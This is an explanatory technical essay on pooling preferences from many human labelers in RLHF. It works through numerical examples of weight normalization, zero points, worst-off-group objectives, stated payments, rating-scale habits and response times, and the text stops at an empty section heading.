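Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each labeler a list of weights on features that a network extracts from the text. They assume that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, and that each list of weights has Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at most B. Both limits are the same for all labelers.

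A limit changes only the weights of labelers who exceed it, so it is not a normalization. Suppose labeler 1 puts a weight of 3 on accuracy and 4 on warmth, and labeler 2 puts 1 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The table shows the average of their weights under four rules. The last column gives the loss of warmth that one more unit of accuracy would offset under the averaged reward.

| Rule | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Average | Warmth per unit of accuracy |
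|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1.0 |
| Length at most 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| Length exactly 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Entries sum to 1 | (0.43, 0.57) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.29) | 2.5 |

Labeler 2 gains from every step down the table. (The second row assumes that the limit shortens labeler 1's list without turning it, which holds if the features vary equally in all directions.)

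The designers have a technical reason to keep the limits low. One term in Park and colleagues' error bound grows with R_max, because people nearly always choose the same response when the rewards are very different, and those choices give little information about the size of the gap. When R_max doubles from 1 logit to 2, that term requires about 35 times as many comparisons from each person for the same guarantee. A low limit therefore improves the theoretical guarantee but disadvantages labelers with strong preferences.

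### Two ways to normalize a list of weights

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use both normalizations in the bottom rows. They asked 26 people to compare possible outcomes of a system for allocating donated hearts, described by six objectives such as life years gained and miles traveled, and fitted each participant's weights on the objectives. They call dividing the weights by their sum equivalent to dividing them by their Euclidean length. This is true for a single participant, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes none of that participant's choices.

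The two rules are not equivalent across people. Labeler 1's list (3, 4) becomes (0.43, 0.57) when the entries must sum to 1 and (0.6, 0.8) when the Euclidean length must be 1, while labeler 2's list (1, 0) stays the same under both. Switching from the sum rule to the length rule therefore multiplies labeler 1's influence by 1.4 and doesn't increase labeler 2's. The factor is the sum of a person's entries divided by the list's Euclidean length. With six objectives, it ranges from 1 for someone who cares about only one objective to √6, about 2.4, for someone who cares equally about all six. If a developer averages the lists of one person of each kind, the first person's objective gets 58% of the total weight under the sum rule and 41% under the length rule.

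In an appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues say that averaging requires a common normalization, and they define their average over lists of weights with equal Euclidean length. The average weights in their main text sum to 1, with 0.37 on life years and 0.28 on survival while waiting. Averaging lists of equal length and then rescaling the result to sum to 1 can give different weights from averaging lists that each sum to 1. For labelers 1 and 2, the first method gives (0.67, 0.33) and the second gives (0.71, 0.29).

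Their main comparison would probably come out the same under either normalization. In simulation, the policy they optimized did better than the current American one on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance, to which participants gave the least weight. But the choice of normalization could change which of two good policies scores higher when their scores are close.

The two rules are related to range and variance normalization. Zilberstein and colleagues scale each of the six objectives from 0 to 1, with higher values better, so a participant's weights sum to the difference in reward between a result that scores 1 on every objective and one that scores 0 on every objective. Dividing by this sum is range normalization over a reference set that includes results no policy could achieve. Dividing by the Euclidean length of the weights matches variance normalization if the objectives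 are independent and have equal variance.

Both rules also depend on how the features are measured. If a developer doubles the numbers on the warmth scale, Labeler 1's weight on warmth falls from 4 to 2 and the sum of their entries falls from 7 to 5. After normalization, Labeler 1 has 40% more influence with the same preferences. For heart transplants, clinical experts helped choose the objectives, and people can debate whether 0 and 1 are sensibly placed on each scale. A reward model's features come from inside a network, and nobody chose their scales. The weights on these features can also be negative, so a developer would have to add up absolute values to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

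### The zero point

Park and colleagues combine the labelers' rewards for a response through

(1/α) × log(average of exp(α r_i)).

The combined reward approaches the plain average as α approaches 0, and the lowest reward anyone gives the response as α approaches minus infinity. A negative α therefore gives more weight to people who are badly off.

They support these rules with six axioms from social choice theory. Raising someone's reward must not lower the combined reward (monotonicity), and swapping two people must make no difference (symmetry). Small changes must have small effects (continuity). People who are indifferent between two options must not affect how those options rank (independence of unconcerned agents), and adding a constant to the rewards must not change the choice (translation independence). Moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not lower the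 combined reward (the Pigou-Dalton principle). In its usual form, this principle excludes positive values of α. At α = 1, for example, rewards of 2 and 0 combine to 1.43, but evening them out to 1 and 1 lowers the combined reward to 1.

Translation independence guarantees the same choice when everyone's rewards rise by the same amount, but the Bradley-Terry model leaves a separate shift undetermined for each labeler. Suppose response A is worth 2 to labeler 1 and 0 to labeler 2, and response B is worth 0 and 1. At α = −1, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.38. Adding 1 to labeler 1's rewards for both responses changes none of labeler 1's choices, but A then scores 0.64 and B scores 1, so B wins. Only the plain average is unaffected by such shifts in its choice, and under it A leads by half a point both times.

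In practice, the form of the reward model fixes each labeler's shift. A weighted sum of features has no constant term, so a response whose features are all zero gets a reward of 0 from everyone. Suppose the only feature is formality, and labeler 1 has a weight of 1 on it and labeler 2 a weight of −1. A response with formality x is then worth x to labeler 1 and −x to labeler 2, and the rule that maximizes the lowest reward always picks x = 0. If the network had measured formality from a point one unit lower, the rewards would be x + 1 and −x − 1. Every comparison would be the same, but the rule would pick x = −1. Labeler 2 would get the more casual responses they like only because the network measured formality from a different point.

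Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) explicitly address the zero point in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They divide the labelers into parties, each a single person or a group, and fit a reward to each party. The developer then chooses whether to measure welfare by the average of the parties' rewards, their geometric mean (the Nash rule) or the lowest of them. The geometric mean makes sense only for positive numbers, so they add a constant C_0 to every party's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. If the weight vectors have norm at most B and the feature vectors have norm at most L, any C_0 above B × L is large enough.

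They note that C_0 cancels out of every comparison, but that different values of C_0 can lead to different best policies. Suppose B × L is 3. Before the constant is added, response A is worth 3 to party 1 and −2 to party 2, and response B is worth 0 to both.

| C_0 | Product of rewards for A | Product of rewards for B | Nash rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 4 × 4 = 16 | B |
| 6 | 9 × 4 = 36 | 6 × 6 = 36 | tie |
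| 10 | 13 × 8 = 104 | 10 × 10 = 100 | A |

When C_0 is low, A would leave party 2 close to zero, so the Nash product protects party 2. As C_0 grows, equal gains in reward become almost equal percentage gains for everyone, and the Nash rule approaches the utilitarian sum, which ranks A higher. Raising C_0 therefore moves the rule from one theory of fairness towards another, to party 1's benefit. Zhong and colleagues state all their guarantees for a fixed C_0 but offer no way to tell which value is right.

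Park and colleagues point out that Zhong's rules give the same ranking when everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, but not always when the same amount is added to them. The reverse is true of Park's rules, which therefore need a natural unit of reward. If A is worth 3 to one labeler and 0 to another, and B is worth 1 to each, A wins at α = −0.4, but B wins if everyone's rewards double. A developer who reuses a value of α in a project with less noisy labelers, whose learned rewards are larger, changes how much the worse-off count.

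They also mention a fix for each family. In Zhong's Nash rule, one can subtract each person's lowest reward before multiplying, as Nash's bargaining solution suggests, so that adding a constant to one person's rewards no longer affects the result. For their own rule, they propose dividing each person's rewards by that person's lowest reward. This works only if all the rewards are positive. If someone's lowest reward is −1, dividing by it reverses their preferences.

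Park and colleagues' second method has labelers divide 100% among the possible responses, and the developer pools these percentages. Park and colleagues state that pooling gives the same result as combining rewards if all labelers' rewards have a common lower bound. The condition in the May 2024 version of the paper is too weak. For example, if two responses are worth 0 and 2 to labeler 1, and 1 and 0 to labeler 2, both labelers have a lowest reward of 0. But at α = 1, pooling the percentages gives the first response 43%, while combining the rewards gives it 31%. Except at α = 0, the general guarantee requires the sum of exp(r_i) over all responses to be the same for every labeler. Pooling imposes this automatically, because every labeler divides the same 100%, however much they care.

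### The worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a proof that one shared reward must serve some groups badly. The derived shortfall is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and for smaller groups. In a film-review example, most labelers wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted short answers, and the trained model wrote very positive text without keeping it short.

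This method fits several rewards with an expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm alternates between estimating which reward best explains each labeler's choices and refitting each reward to the choices of the labelers matched to it, so nobody has to specify which group a labeler belongs to. The language model is then trained to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

This objective compares reward levels across groups, but a Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine those levels. In the first example with two people, the worst-off rule's choice depended on whose rewards had been raised by 1. Here, the objective favors a group whose fitted rewards happen to be low, whether or not its members are badly off, so the developer has to set each group's zero point by some other rule.

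Chakraborty and colleagues' own measure of harm would avoid the problem of shifts. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward a model trained only for that group would achieve minus the reward the shared model achieves, both measured by that group's reward function. Any constant added to the function cancels in the subtraction. A developer could train the shared model to minimize the largest gap. The gaps would still be in logits, so a group of careful labelers would tend to have larger gaps than a group of careless ones with the same tastes.

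The rules also differ in how they count groups. Zhong and colleagues give each party the same weight, so if a party of 100 people and a party of 10,000 disagree, each member of the smaller party counts 100 times as much as a member of the larger one. Splitting a party into two identical halves doubles its weight in the average but has no effect on a rule that uses only the lowest reward. Neither rule follows from the comparisons, and Zhong and colleagues say that equal weights are a normative choice made outside their analysis.

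Limited data also affects how much influence each party has. To guard against estimation error, Zhong and colleagues score each policy by the least favorable rewards that are still plausible given the comparisons. If a policy has an estimated reward of 1 for each of two parties, with a margin of error of 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, its scores are 0.8 and 0.2. A rule that prioritizes the worst-off party then favors the second party because its reward is less certain.

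Later work has mostly extended these methods in other directions. Zhong and colleagues report that Lee and others (2026) replaced fixed parties with users whose preferences vary with their context, and that Xiong and Singh (2025) found a more efficient way to optimize nonlinear combinations of many groups' rewards. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) showed that labelers can manipulate both Zhong's method and MaxMin-RLHF, and proposed taking the median of the labelers' weights on each feature. A median keeps an extreme weight from dominating, whatever its unit, but ignores how much more the labeler who gave it cares about the feature.

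### How many comparisons each person must answer

A labeler's own weights can be learned only from that labeler's choices. If a network has d features and a labeler answers n comparisons, estimating that person's weights separately gives a squared error roughly proportional to d/n. Park and Zhong both reduce this error by assuming that people's weights differ in only a few underlying directions, which can be estimated from everyone's data.

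In Zhong and colleagues' bound, the squared error is at most proportional to

(1/n) × (r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)),

where r is the number of shared directions, M the number of parties and δ the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 features, 5 directions, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the bracket comes to about 210 instead of 1,000. With 100 parties it comes to about 1,760, so sharing no longer helps the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that n is much larger than d, which here means well over 1,000 comparisons from each party. An organized group might supply that many. The people in the Community Alignment data answered about 65 each.

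Park and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. Even if the shared directions are known perfectly, no method can guarantee that a person's loss in reward shrinks faster than the square root of k/n, where k is the number of directions and n is the number of answers from that person. Halving the loss takes four times as many answers from that person, however many other people take part.

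Even with only six weights to fit, participants in the heart study needed about 40 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74, although Zilberstein and colleagues chose each question based on the previous answers. The fitted weights predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80% after excluding those that the participant called too close to decide. People who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the researchers removed them, so their preferences had no influence.

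A developer who wants the average reward needs to know only how preferences are distributed across the population, not each person's weights. One answer per labeler is generally not enough to learn that distribution. In the earlier population, where 70% prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 3, A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, the same rate as if everyone preferred A by about 0.10 logits.

Asking each labeler for a second answer distinguishes the two cases. Suppose each person compares two different pairs, so that nobody repeats a remembered answer, and the responses differ in the same way in both pairs. In the united population, 0.526², or 27.7%, pick the A-like response both times. In the divided population, the figure is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.047², or 37.5%, because people who pick it once are likely to belong to the group that likes it.

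Two answers per person can even determine the whole distribution of preference strength if its shape is known. If the distribution is normal, the developer needs only its average and its spread. For a given overall win rate, a wider spread always raises the share of people who pick the A-like response twice, so only one average and one spread fit both the win rate and that share. Two answers are also enough if people fall into two groups known to be of equal size, because the same two frequencies then determine how often each group picks A.

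The condition matters a lot. For the 70/30 population, the normal assumption and the equal-groups assumption both give an average preference of about 0.17 logits for A, although the true average favors B by 0.2. Both assumptions are symmetric, so they favor the majority's preferred response, as the sign estimator does. A third answer from each labeler makes the error detectable, because 27.4% of the divided population pick the A-like response three times, while either symmetric assumption predicts about 30%. If the developer knows that there are exactly two groups, three answers per labeler determine the groups' sizes and preferences without assuming symmetry.

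Even then, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in measuring the minority's choices. The minority's preference of 3 logits corresponds to picking A 4.7% of the time. If the developer's estimate of that rate is off by up to two percentage points, the estimated preference could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.6 logits, and the population average anywhere from −0.09 to −0.38. The estimate also still assumes that both groups' choices are equally noisy, because it is in logits.

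## Asking for strength directly: ratings and stated payments

A developer who doubts that choice frequencies show how much labelers care can ask them to state what they would pay for the better response or to rate each response on a scale. To combine the answers, the developer has to decide whether one labeler's dollar or point counts the same as another's.

### The proof that order is not enough

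Whitfill and Slocum use a short proof to argue for asking people how strong their preferences are. Suppose models A and B differ on only two prompts, with A giving the better response to the first and B to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while another cares more about the second and prefers B. They agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their labels are identical, however many they give. A training method that uses only the labels must return the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

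The proof assumes that labelers never err and that they compare only responses to the same prompt. Errors would carry some information about strength of preference, but Whitfill and Slocum separately reject using them to measure it, because how often people pick a response is a poor guide to how much it matters. The proof also wouldn't cover choices between whole models, since the two developers would answer differently. However, Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

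Stated payments solve this problem because one person states both amounts in the same dollars. But they show which of two people has more at stake only if a dollar is worth the same to both.

### Five labelers and 25,000 pairs

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, for about $15 an hour. The labelers compared over 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They put the better response on top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, they instead stated each improvement's value as a multiple of a reference improvement's value. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just picking a response.

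In one example with a high value, 6.34, the prompt asked for common data structures and the worse response was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and one was slightly more formal and informative. These values look sensible, but two examples aren't enough to tell whether the labelers all used dollars in the same way.

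Labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several people labeled. They earned bonuses for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by agreement. This encourages labelers to guess what others would say, which helps in estimating one shared preference but makes it harder to measure how people differ.

### Fitting a reward to payments

The training data now contain a payment w for each pair. It is positive if the labeler would pay to get y instead of z, and negative if they would pay for the reverse. Instead of the logistic loss, the developer minimizes the sum over pairs of

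(r(y) − r(z) − w)².

If several people state payments for the same pair, the squared-error fit sets the difference in reward to the average of their payments, which doesn't require a record of who stated which payment. Suppose that in the 70/30 population from earlier, 70% of labelers say they would pay $1 for response A over response B, and 30% say they would pay $3 for B over A. The fitted difference, A minus B, is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B ranks first, whereas the pooled Bradley-Terry model ranked A first.

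Stated payments also put no limit on a labeler's influence. If rewards are weighted sums of features, someone who would pay ten times as much for everything has ten times the effect on the fitted weights, whereas a labeler's influence on the pooled Bradley-Terry model levels off as their preferences get stronger. Unlimited influence is an advantage if payments measure what people have at stake, but a weakness if they don't, because a labeler who types 1,000 can outweigh hundreds who type 1.

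Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation rather than adding the raw payments. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the rewards by one positive number leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. But the theorem concerns a single preference, and their proposal divides different people's payments by different numbers. This is variance normalization, with the pairs each labeler happened to receive as the reference set.

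In the 70/30 example, suppose that each labeler states payments of the same size on every pair, positive about as often as negative. The standard deviation of the majority's payments is then $1, and that of the minority's is $3. After the division, every payment is +1 or −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and A wins. The developer has asked how strongly people feel and then taken a majority vote. (The signs matter here. If a developer computed the standard deviation from the amounts alone, a labeler who would pay exactly $5 for every improvement would have a standard deviation of zero, and one who always stayed close to $5 would have enormous influence.)

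Whitfill and Slocum can defend the division for their own purpose. They say in a footnote that they are optimizing a single preference, the developer's, not aggregating preferences across people. Their five labelers then give five imperfect estimates of the same values, and if one of them habitually types numbers twice as large, dividing by the standard deviation corrects for that. If the labelers are instead reporting their own preferences, the division determines how much each person's preferences count relative to the others', and the footnote gives no reason to weight them that way.

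Whitfill and Slocum plot all the labelers' normalized payments together. The plot has one peak and thin tails, which they take as a sign that differences between labelers cause no problem in aggregate. But normalization gives every labeler's payments a standard deviation of 1, so the plot would look the same even if one labeler cared ten times as much as the others. Whitfill and Slocum also count the plot's shape as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the shape isn't logistic. But the model only assumes that the noise in a single choice is logistic. It assumes nothing about how reward differences vary from pair to pair.

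### What the payments improved

The experiments compare two ways of adjusting a language model without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, treating (1/λ) × log(π(y)/π_base(y)) as the reward. The new version fits the same quantity to payments by minimizing squared error.

On pairs held out from training, the version trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors would be similar if the payments were only noise, but a model fit to pure noise by squared error learns to predict differences near zero, which keeps its error low. If DPO's predicted differences were unrelated to the payments and varied 13% more than the payments did, a model that always predicted zero would also have 56% less error than DPO. The result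 shows that DPO predicts payments badly, but it doesn't show that payments are predictable.

A more convincing experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could compare the models as a whole. The developer could choose any mixture of the two. If each model always gives the same response to a prompt, DPO favors the model that wins two of the three prompts, while the payment version favors the one whose improvements are worth more in total. Across 401 cases, the labeler liked the model given more weight at least as much as the other 90.27% of the time with the payment version and 83.29% of the time with DPO.

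The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The payment version succeeded in 44 of them and DPO in 16, which adds up to 60 because a labeler who liked both models equally counts as a success for each method. This must have happened 12 times. In the 36 cases with a clear preference, the payment version was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. Whitfill and Slocum note that they piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after promising results, so the margin may somewhat overstate the payment version's advantage. Even so, it is good evidence that payments help to weigh one prompt against another, though it doesn't bear on weighing one person against another.

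In a simulation, an existing reward model acted as the labeler. DPO learned only which response this reward model scored higher, while the payment version learned the exact gap between the scores. The payment version ended with a 50% larger gain in reward over the base model, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many payments as comparisons, but the step counts support a figure nearer a seventh, and only for payments stated without error.

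When they trained on the real payments, the gains were small.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the labeler about which response is better | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighting pairs by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

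Training on payments improved the model's judgment where labelers had stated large amounts and worsened it on matters of style, as one would hope if labelers pay more for substance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, sorted the pairs into substance and style. But both methods agreed with labelers only slightly more often than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as almost 55% more wins without giving a margin of error, and both models lost or tied over 94% of the time.

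The results also depend heavily on λ, which is 10 in the table. At λ = 100, the payment version agreed with labelers 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At λ = 4, both agreed with them 34% of the time.

### What a dollar measures

Suppose r_i(y) is labeler i's reward for y on a scale that is comparable between people, and c_i is the value of a dollar to that labeler on the same scale. The most they would pay to get y instead of z is then (r_i(y) − r_i(z))/c_i. Adding raw payments therefore weights each labeler by 1/c_i. This gives more weight to people for whom a dollar matters little, who are mostly the rich, rather than to precise labelers, as adding logits does.

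Economists often make the simplifying assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. Someone earning $200,000 would then pay ten times as much for an improvement as someone earning $20,000 who benefits equally. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. That is reasonable for small sums, but it applies to each person separately, so c_i can still differ between people.

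Dividing each labeler's stated payments by their standard deviation cancels c_i, but it can also erase real differences in what labelers have at stake. Suppose labeler 1 would pay $1 for A over B, and labeler 2 would pay $3 for B over A. The raw sum favors B by $2. If labeler 1's payments have a standard deviation of $0.50 and labeler 2's have one of $2, the normalized payments are 2 and 1.5, and A wins. This corrects for wealth if labeler 2 states larger amounts because she is richer, but it erases a real difference if she does so because she relies on the responses for her work and labeler 1 is only curious. Her payments could be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

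A developer who knows people's incomes could divide each payment by income instead, which would keep differences in stakes and remove those due to income. This method relies on the assumption about how the value of a dollar falls as income rises, and it ignores savings, debts, dependents and local prices, which would matter in a sample recruited from dozens of countries.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum would have preferred to collect real money, and they cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. If everyone overstated by the same factor, it would do no harm, but someone who alone triples every figure gets three times the influence unless the developer normalizes.

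Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a procedure that gives people a financial incentive to state accurately what they would pay for an item. Someone states the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the stated amount, they buy at the drawn price, and otherwise they buy nothing. A person who values an item at $4 gains nothing by stating $6, because the answer changes the outcome only when the price falls between $4 and $6, and then they overpay. *PRISM-X* describes an experiment that used this procedure to ask what people would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models, up to $10. The researchers first checked that participants understood the rules, but no money changed hands, so participants had no financial incentive to answer accurately.

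Giving each labeler the same fixed budget would keep both wealth and inflated numbers from affecting the results. Whitfill and Slocum describe payments out of a fixed total in a figure caption, but their instructions to labelers mention no budget, and they list the idea as future work. In the earlier example with a medical prompt and a poem, the patient had preferences of 6 and 0.2 logits, and each of the two readers had opposing preferences of 0.4 and 1. If everyone divides 100 tokens in proportion to how much they care, the patient puts 97 on the medical prompt and 3 on the poem, while the two readers together put 57 and 143. The patient then gets the preferred response on the medical prompt, and the readers get theirs on the poem.

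The budget is also a normalization. It makes everyone's tokens add up to the same total, so everyone has equal influence, including someone who hardly cares about either prompt.

### How people use a rating scale

Ratings require no money, but a point on a scale has no meaning outside the scale. Whitfill and Slocum complain that a score of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5, while $5 really is five times $1. Between people there is the further difficulty that everyone uses the scale differently. A simple model is that labeler i gives response y the rating

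a_i + b_i × r_i(y),

where a_i is how generous the labeler is and b_i is how many points they use for one unit of reward. The scale also cuts off anything beyond its ends.

Suppose labeler 1's ratings of many responses have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8, and labeler 2's have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 25.

| | Labeler 1: A, B | Labeler 2: A, B | Total: A, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
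| Raw ratings | 75, 65 | 40, 60 | 115, 125 | B |
| Minus each labeler's average | +5, −5 | −5, +15 | 0, +10 | B |
| Then divided by their standard deviation | +0.63, −0.63 | −0.20, +0.60 | +0.43, −0.03 | A |

Subtracting each labeler's average rating removes a_i. Both labelers rated both responses, so this shifts each labeler's ratings of A and B equally and leaves B's lead over A unchanged. The subtraction matters when people rate different responses. If only labeler 1 had rated A and only labeler 2 had rated B, A would lead by 75 to 60 on raw ratings because labeler 1 is generous, and B would lead by 15 to 5 after the subtraction.

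But some people may have a low average because every model serves them badly, for instance in their dialect, rather than because they rate harshly. Subtracting their average removes the evidence of this, which is harmless for a utilitarian sum but not for a rule that gives priority to the worst-off.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes both b_i and the real strength of a labeler's preferences. Labeler 1's ratings could be narrow because she avoids the ends of the scale, or because she finds most responses about equally good. A developer could ask everyone to rate the same two texts, such as gibberish and an expert's answer, and rescale each person's ratings so that these get 0 and 100. That would separate rating habits from strength of preference only if the gibberish is equally bad for everyone and the expert's answer equally good, and assuming this is itself an interpersonal comparison.

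The same question arises with short scales. HelpSteer2's labelers scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one, regardless of who gave the scores, so a labeler who uses only 3 and 4 can't register a significant preference. Training on scores also didn't eliminate the overconfidence of their Bradley-Terry models. A squared-error model they trained on aggregated scores predicted a gap of 1.22 points on contested pairs and 1.57 where labelers agreed.

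### Ratings from 1,500 people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows these differences in practice because it links every rating to the person who gave it. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the system recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The researchers chose ratings because they can express intensity, and because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

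The raw ratings cluster at 1, 50 and 100. A 50 may mean that the response was middling or that the participant never touched the slider. The scale ends at 1 and 100, so a participant who gave 100 to one response can't rate the next one higher, even if they think it is far better.

How people used the slider also depended on the stage of the conversation. For the opening prompt, participants rated up to four responses from different models, and most used more than half of the scale. Afterwards they rated pairs of responses from the model they had liked best, and these ratings were higher and closer together. Normalized scores can therefore depend on how long a participant continues. Suppose a participant's opening ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and their later ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Their overall standard deviation is 25.5 if they stop after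 two turns and 18.1 if they continue for ten, so dividing by it makes each slider point count 1.4 times as much in the longer conversation. The researchers normalized scores over all the ratings and also over the opening ratings only. The second method avoids the problem.

They also ranked the 21 models using several formulas for combining ratings, some of which first normalized each participant's ratings. The best and worst models kept their places, but the ranks in the middle shifted. In a separate analysis, they chose models by average rating, which assumes that everyone uses the scale alike, and then repeated the analysis using how often participants picked each model. The conclusions were similar, which is reassuring about differences in scale use, though the second measure avoids those differences by ignoring intensity.

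In hindsight, the researchers thought it might have been better to collect rankings as well as ratings, or to ask about willingness to pay. Two years later, *PRISM-X* collected ratings, rankings and willingness to pay from 530 of the same people. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary one, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, one also fitted to that participant's own ratings, and one given a description of the participant. The analysis of ratings gives each participant a separate baseline, which corrects for some people rating higher overall than others but counts a ten-point gap the same for everyone.

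| Compared with the ordinary model | Rating | Weekly payment | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the participant's own ratings | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 13 |
| Given a description of the participant | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 16 |

On average, then, ratings and stated payments rank the models in the same order, and the differences between models are nearly proportional in the two units. Averaging over hundreds of people largely evens out differences in how individuals use rating scales and value money, but it would also hide a case where a well-off minority wanted the opposite of everyone else.

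Ratings and payments agree less closely for individuals, with the same model as the favorite 72.3% of the time. Participants also ranked the models directly in the same session, and the favorite in that ranking matched the favorite implied by their ratings only 68.8% of the time. Much of the apparent difference in how two people use a scale may therefore be inconsistency within each of them, and a developer who estimates someone's standard deviation from a handful of ratings will partly be measuring that inconsistency. An inconsistent labeler's ratings spread out more, so dividing by the standard deviation lowers their influence even if they care as much as anyone else.

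## Response times as a sign of preference strength

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Software can easily record how long a labeler takes to choose, and unlike ratings or stated payments, this requires no extra judgments from the labeler. To turn these times into rewards, a developer needs a theory of how preference strength affects speed. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978.

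### Evidence and thresholds

Imagine a pointer that starts at zero when a labeler begins to compare responses y and z. It drifts towards y at a rate d, which is the labeler's reward for y minus their reward for z, while random jitter pushes it back and forth. The labeler picks y when the pointer reaches a threshold h and picks z when it reaches −h. A cautious labeler has a high threshold, so they take longer and choose more consistently. If the jitter has a standard size of 1, the labeler picks y with probability

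σ(2hd).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with choice noise of 1/(2h), so in this model the noisy labelers are the hasty ones.

The average decision time follows from where the pointer stops. The jitter averages out to zero, so the pointer's average final position is d times the average time. It always stops at h or −h, so its average final position is also h times the gap between the share of y picks and the share of z picks. Therefore

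(share of y − share of z) / average time = d/h.

A labeler with no preference takes h² on average to decide, and the time falls as the preference gets stronger. The recorded time also includes reading and clicking, which psychologists call non-decision time and subtract before estimating preference strength.

### Two labelers who choose alike

Suppose two labelers each pick their preferred response 88% of the time, but labeler 2 takes four times as long.

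| | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 88% | 88% |
| Average decision time | 0.76 minutes | 3.05 minutes |
| From choices alone: 2hd | 2 | 2 |
| From choices divided by time: d/h | 1 | 0.25 |
| From both together: d | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rows above it, which gives 2d², then halving and taking the square root. If the labelers prefer opposite responses, their Bradley-Terry rewards cancel. Dividing choices by time gives labeler 1 four times labeler 2's influence, and using both measures gives labeler 1 twice labeler 2's influence. Cautious labelers get more influence when the reward depends on choices alone, and hasty labelers get more when choices are divided by time.

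The last row removes the threshold, but it settles the matter only if the jitter has the same size for both people. Labeler 2 could be identical to labeler 1 except that her pointer moves at a quarter of the speed, perhaps because she is working in a second language. Slowing the whole process down leaves her choices unchanged and quadruples her times, as in the table. No number of choices and times could distinguish this slow labeler from a cautious one who cares half as much. Non-decision time also differs between people, since some read faster than others.

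### What economists can infer without the diffusion model

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how much response times reveal under weaker assumptions. In its model, each time a person compares two options, their momentary preference is their true preference plus random noise that averages zero. The only assumption about time is that stronger momentary preferences produce faster choices.

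Suppose we count a person's choices of A and of B in order of speed, fastest first. If A's count is never behind and is sometimes ahead, the person truly prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise. This is because the count up to any given time includes every momentary preference above a certain strength. If preferences for A are at least as common as preferences for B above every level of strength, the average preference must favor A.

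The argument extends to the average reward of a whole population if preference strength affects everyone's response speed in the same way. In the earlier example, 70% of the population prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 3. If everyone has a threshold of ½, so that d is in logits, A wins 53% of all choices but B wins 59% of the very fastest ones. Because the leading option changes with response time, the test is inconclusive, but the developer still learns that the majority's favorite may not have the higher average reward.

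### Dividing choices by times

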